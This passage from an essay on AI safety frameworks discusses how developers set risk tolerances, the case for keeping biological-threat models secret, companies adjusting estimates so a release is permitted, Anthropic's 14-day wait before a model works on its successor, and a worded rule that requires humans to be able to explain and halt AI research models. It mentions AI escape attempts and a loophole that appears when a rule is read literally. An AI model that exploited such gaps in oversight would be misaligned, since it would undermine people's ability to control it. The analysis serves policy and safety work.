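Labeling provisional numbers as provisional also helps. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced, describes many of its details as placeholders. Such a developer can start with preliminary tests that need few resources and leave the harder estimates until its models are capable enough to require them.

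### Secrecy about threats

A detailed account of how a novice could make a biological weapon, with the probability of success at each stage, would help novices by showing them which step most people fail at and where to look for help. Governments might also refuse to reveal how many plots they know about. These are real constraints, and OpenAI gave classified information as one reason for not tracking nuclear weapons.

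But most parts of the novice rule would not help an attacker. A developer can publish the harm, the tolerance, the required failure rate and the reviewer's name. It can keep its test questions and detection methods confidential, and give the full risk model only to a reviewer with security clearance. The reviewer could then tell the public whether the estimates seemed reasonable and how far off they might be.

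The public would still have to trust the reviewer about the number of attempts, which is one of the most important figures. For biological weapons, this seems better than publishing the risk model. But biological weapons would be a poor reason for secrecy about automated research, where the danger doesn't come from terrorists reading the framework.

### Numbers chosen to permit release

A company whose safeguards fail 5 percent of the time would exceed the limit in the novice example, because it would add 0.015 attacks per year. It could comply by raising its tolerance to 0.015, which people would probably notice. Or it could lower its estimate of the number of attempts from 20 to 13, which would bring the added risk to just under 0.01, and few people would be able to object.

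This may be the most serious objection, because none of the arithmetic prevents it. The main defence is to have somebody else choose the numbers. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until regulators do, a developer should consult the public and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. Campos and colleagues would also have a chief risk officer, separate from the managers who make the decisions, to advise and challenge them. That officer would be well placed to maintain the estimate of attempts, and should have to explain any change to the board.

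Stating the purpose also makes it easier to recognise a number chosen for convenience. One example is Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes the company's CEO, Dario Amodei, as saying that the wait is meant to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next one and to give human researchers more time to study it. Amodei acknowledged that 14 days was "much shorter" than the 60 days or more he discussed elsewhere in his essay.

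Reece thinks even the shorter wait would be effective at preventing a runaway loop. Fourteen days seems enough to stop a model from starting on its successor the moment it is finished. It may not be enough for researchers to learn what they need to about the model, which they could check by recording how many of the serious problems they eventually discover turn up after the first two weeks. If most do, the wait is too short for its second purpose. If Anthropic had announced the 14 days without giving a reason, nobody would know what to check.

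### When nobody can defend a number

For some harms, even a wide range would be little more than a guess. Nobody can, for example, count past attempts by AI systems to escape human control and work out how many succeeded. A developer can still write a rule in words, but Koessler and colleagues found that regulators very rarely set limits on risk this way. One of their examples, "only proceed if risk is deemed low", shows why, because it doesn't specify what to look for.

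OpenAI has at least tied its proposed limits to keeping people in control, reasoning that something vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were perfectly aligned. It proposes requiring developers to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each new capability threshold. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, but "sufficient" could mean almost anything, and OpenAI expects the limits to evolve.

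A rule without numbers can be much more definite than this. For AI systems that do AI research, a company might write:

> This rule exists so that people can always understand and stop the AI systems that help build new ones. Each of our new models may not work on its successor until people outside the training team have explained a random sample of its actions and shown that they can halt it at any time. If they find an action they can't explain, or an attempt to halt the model fails, it must stop this work until an outside reviewer agrees the problem is solved.

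This rule doesn't use a probability, and an unlucky sample could miss the one action that mattered. But two people looking at the same records would usually agree on whether the company had complied. The biological rule could work similarly if the developer stopped estimating the number of attempts. It would still specify the harm, the description of the novice, the tests and the reviewer, but would require only that skilled testers with a novice's resources fail to get the help.

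Stating the purpose also helps with cases the company didn't foresee. Suppose it stops using its own models for research and rents a competitor's more capable model to build the next one. The rule covers only "our new models", so someone reading it literally could put the competitor's model to use without checking it. Anyone who had read the stated purpose would know to check it first.
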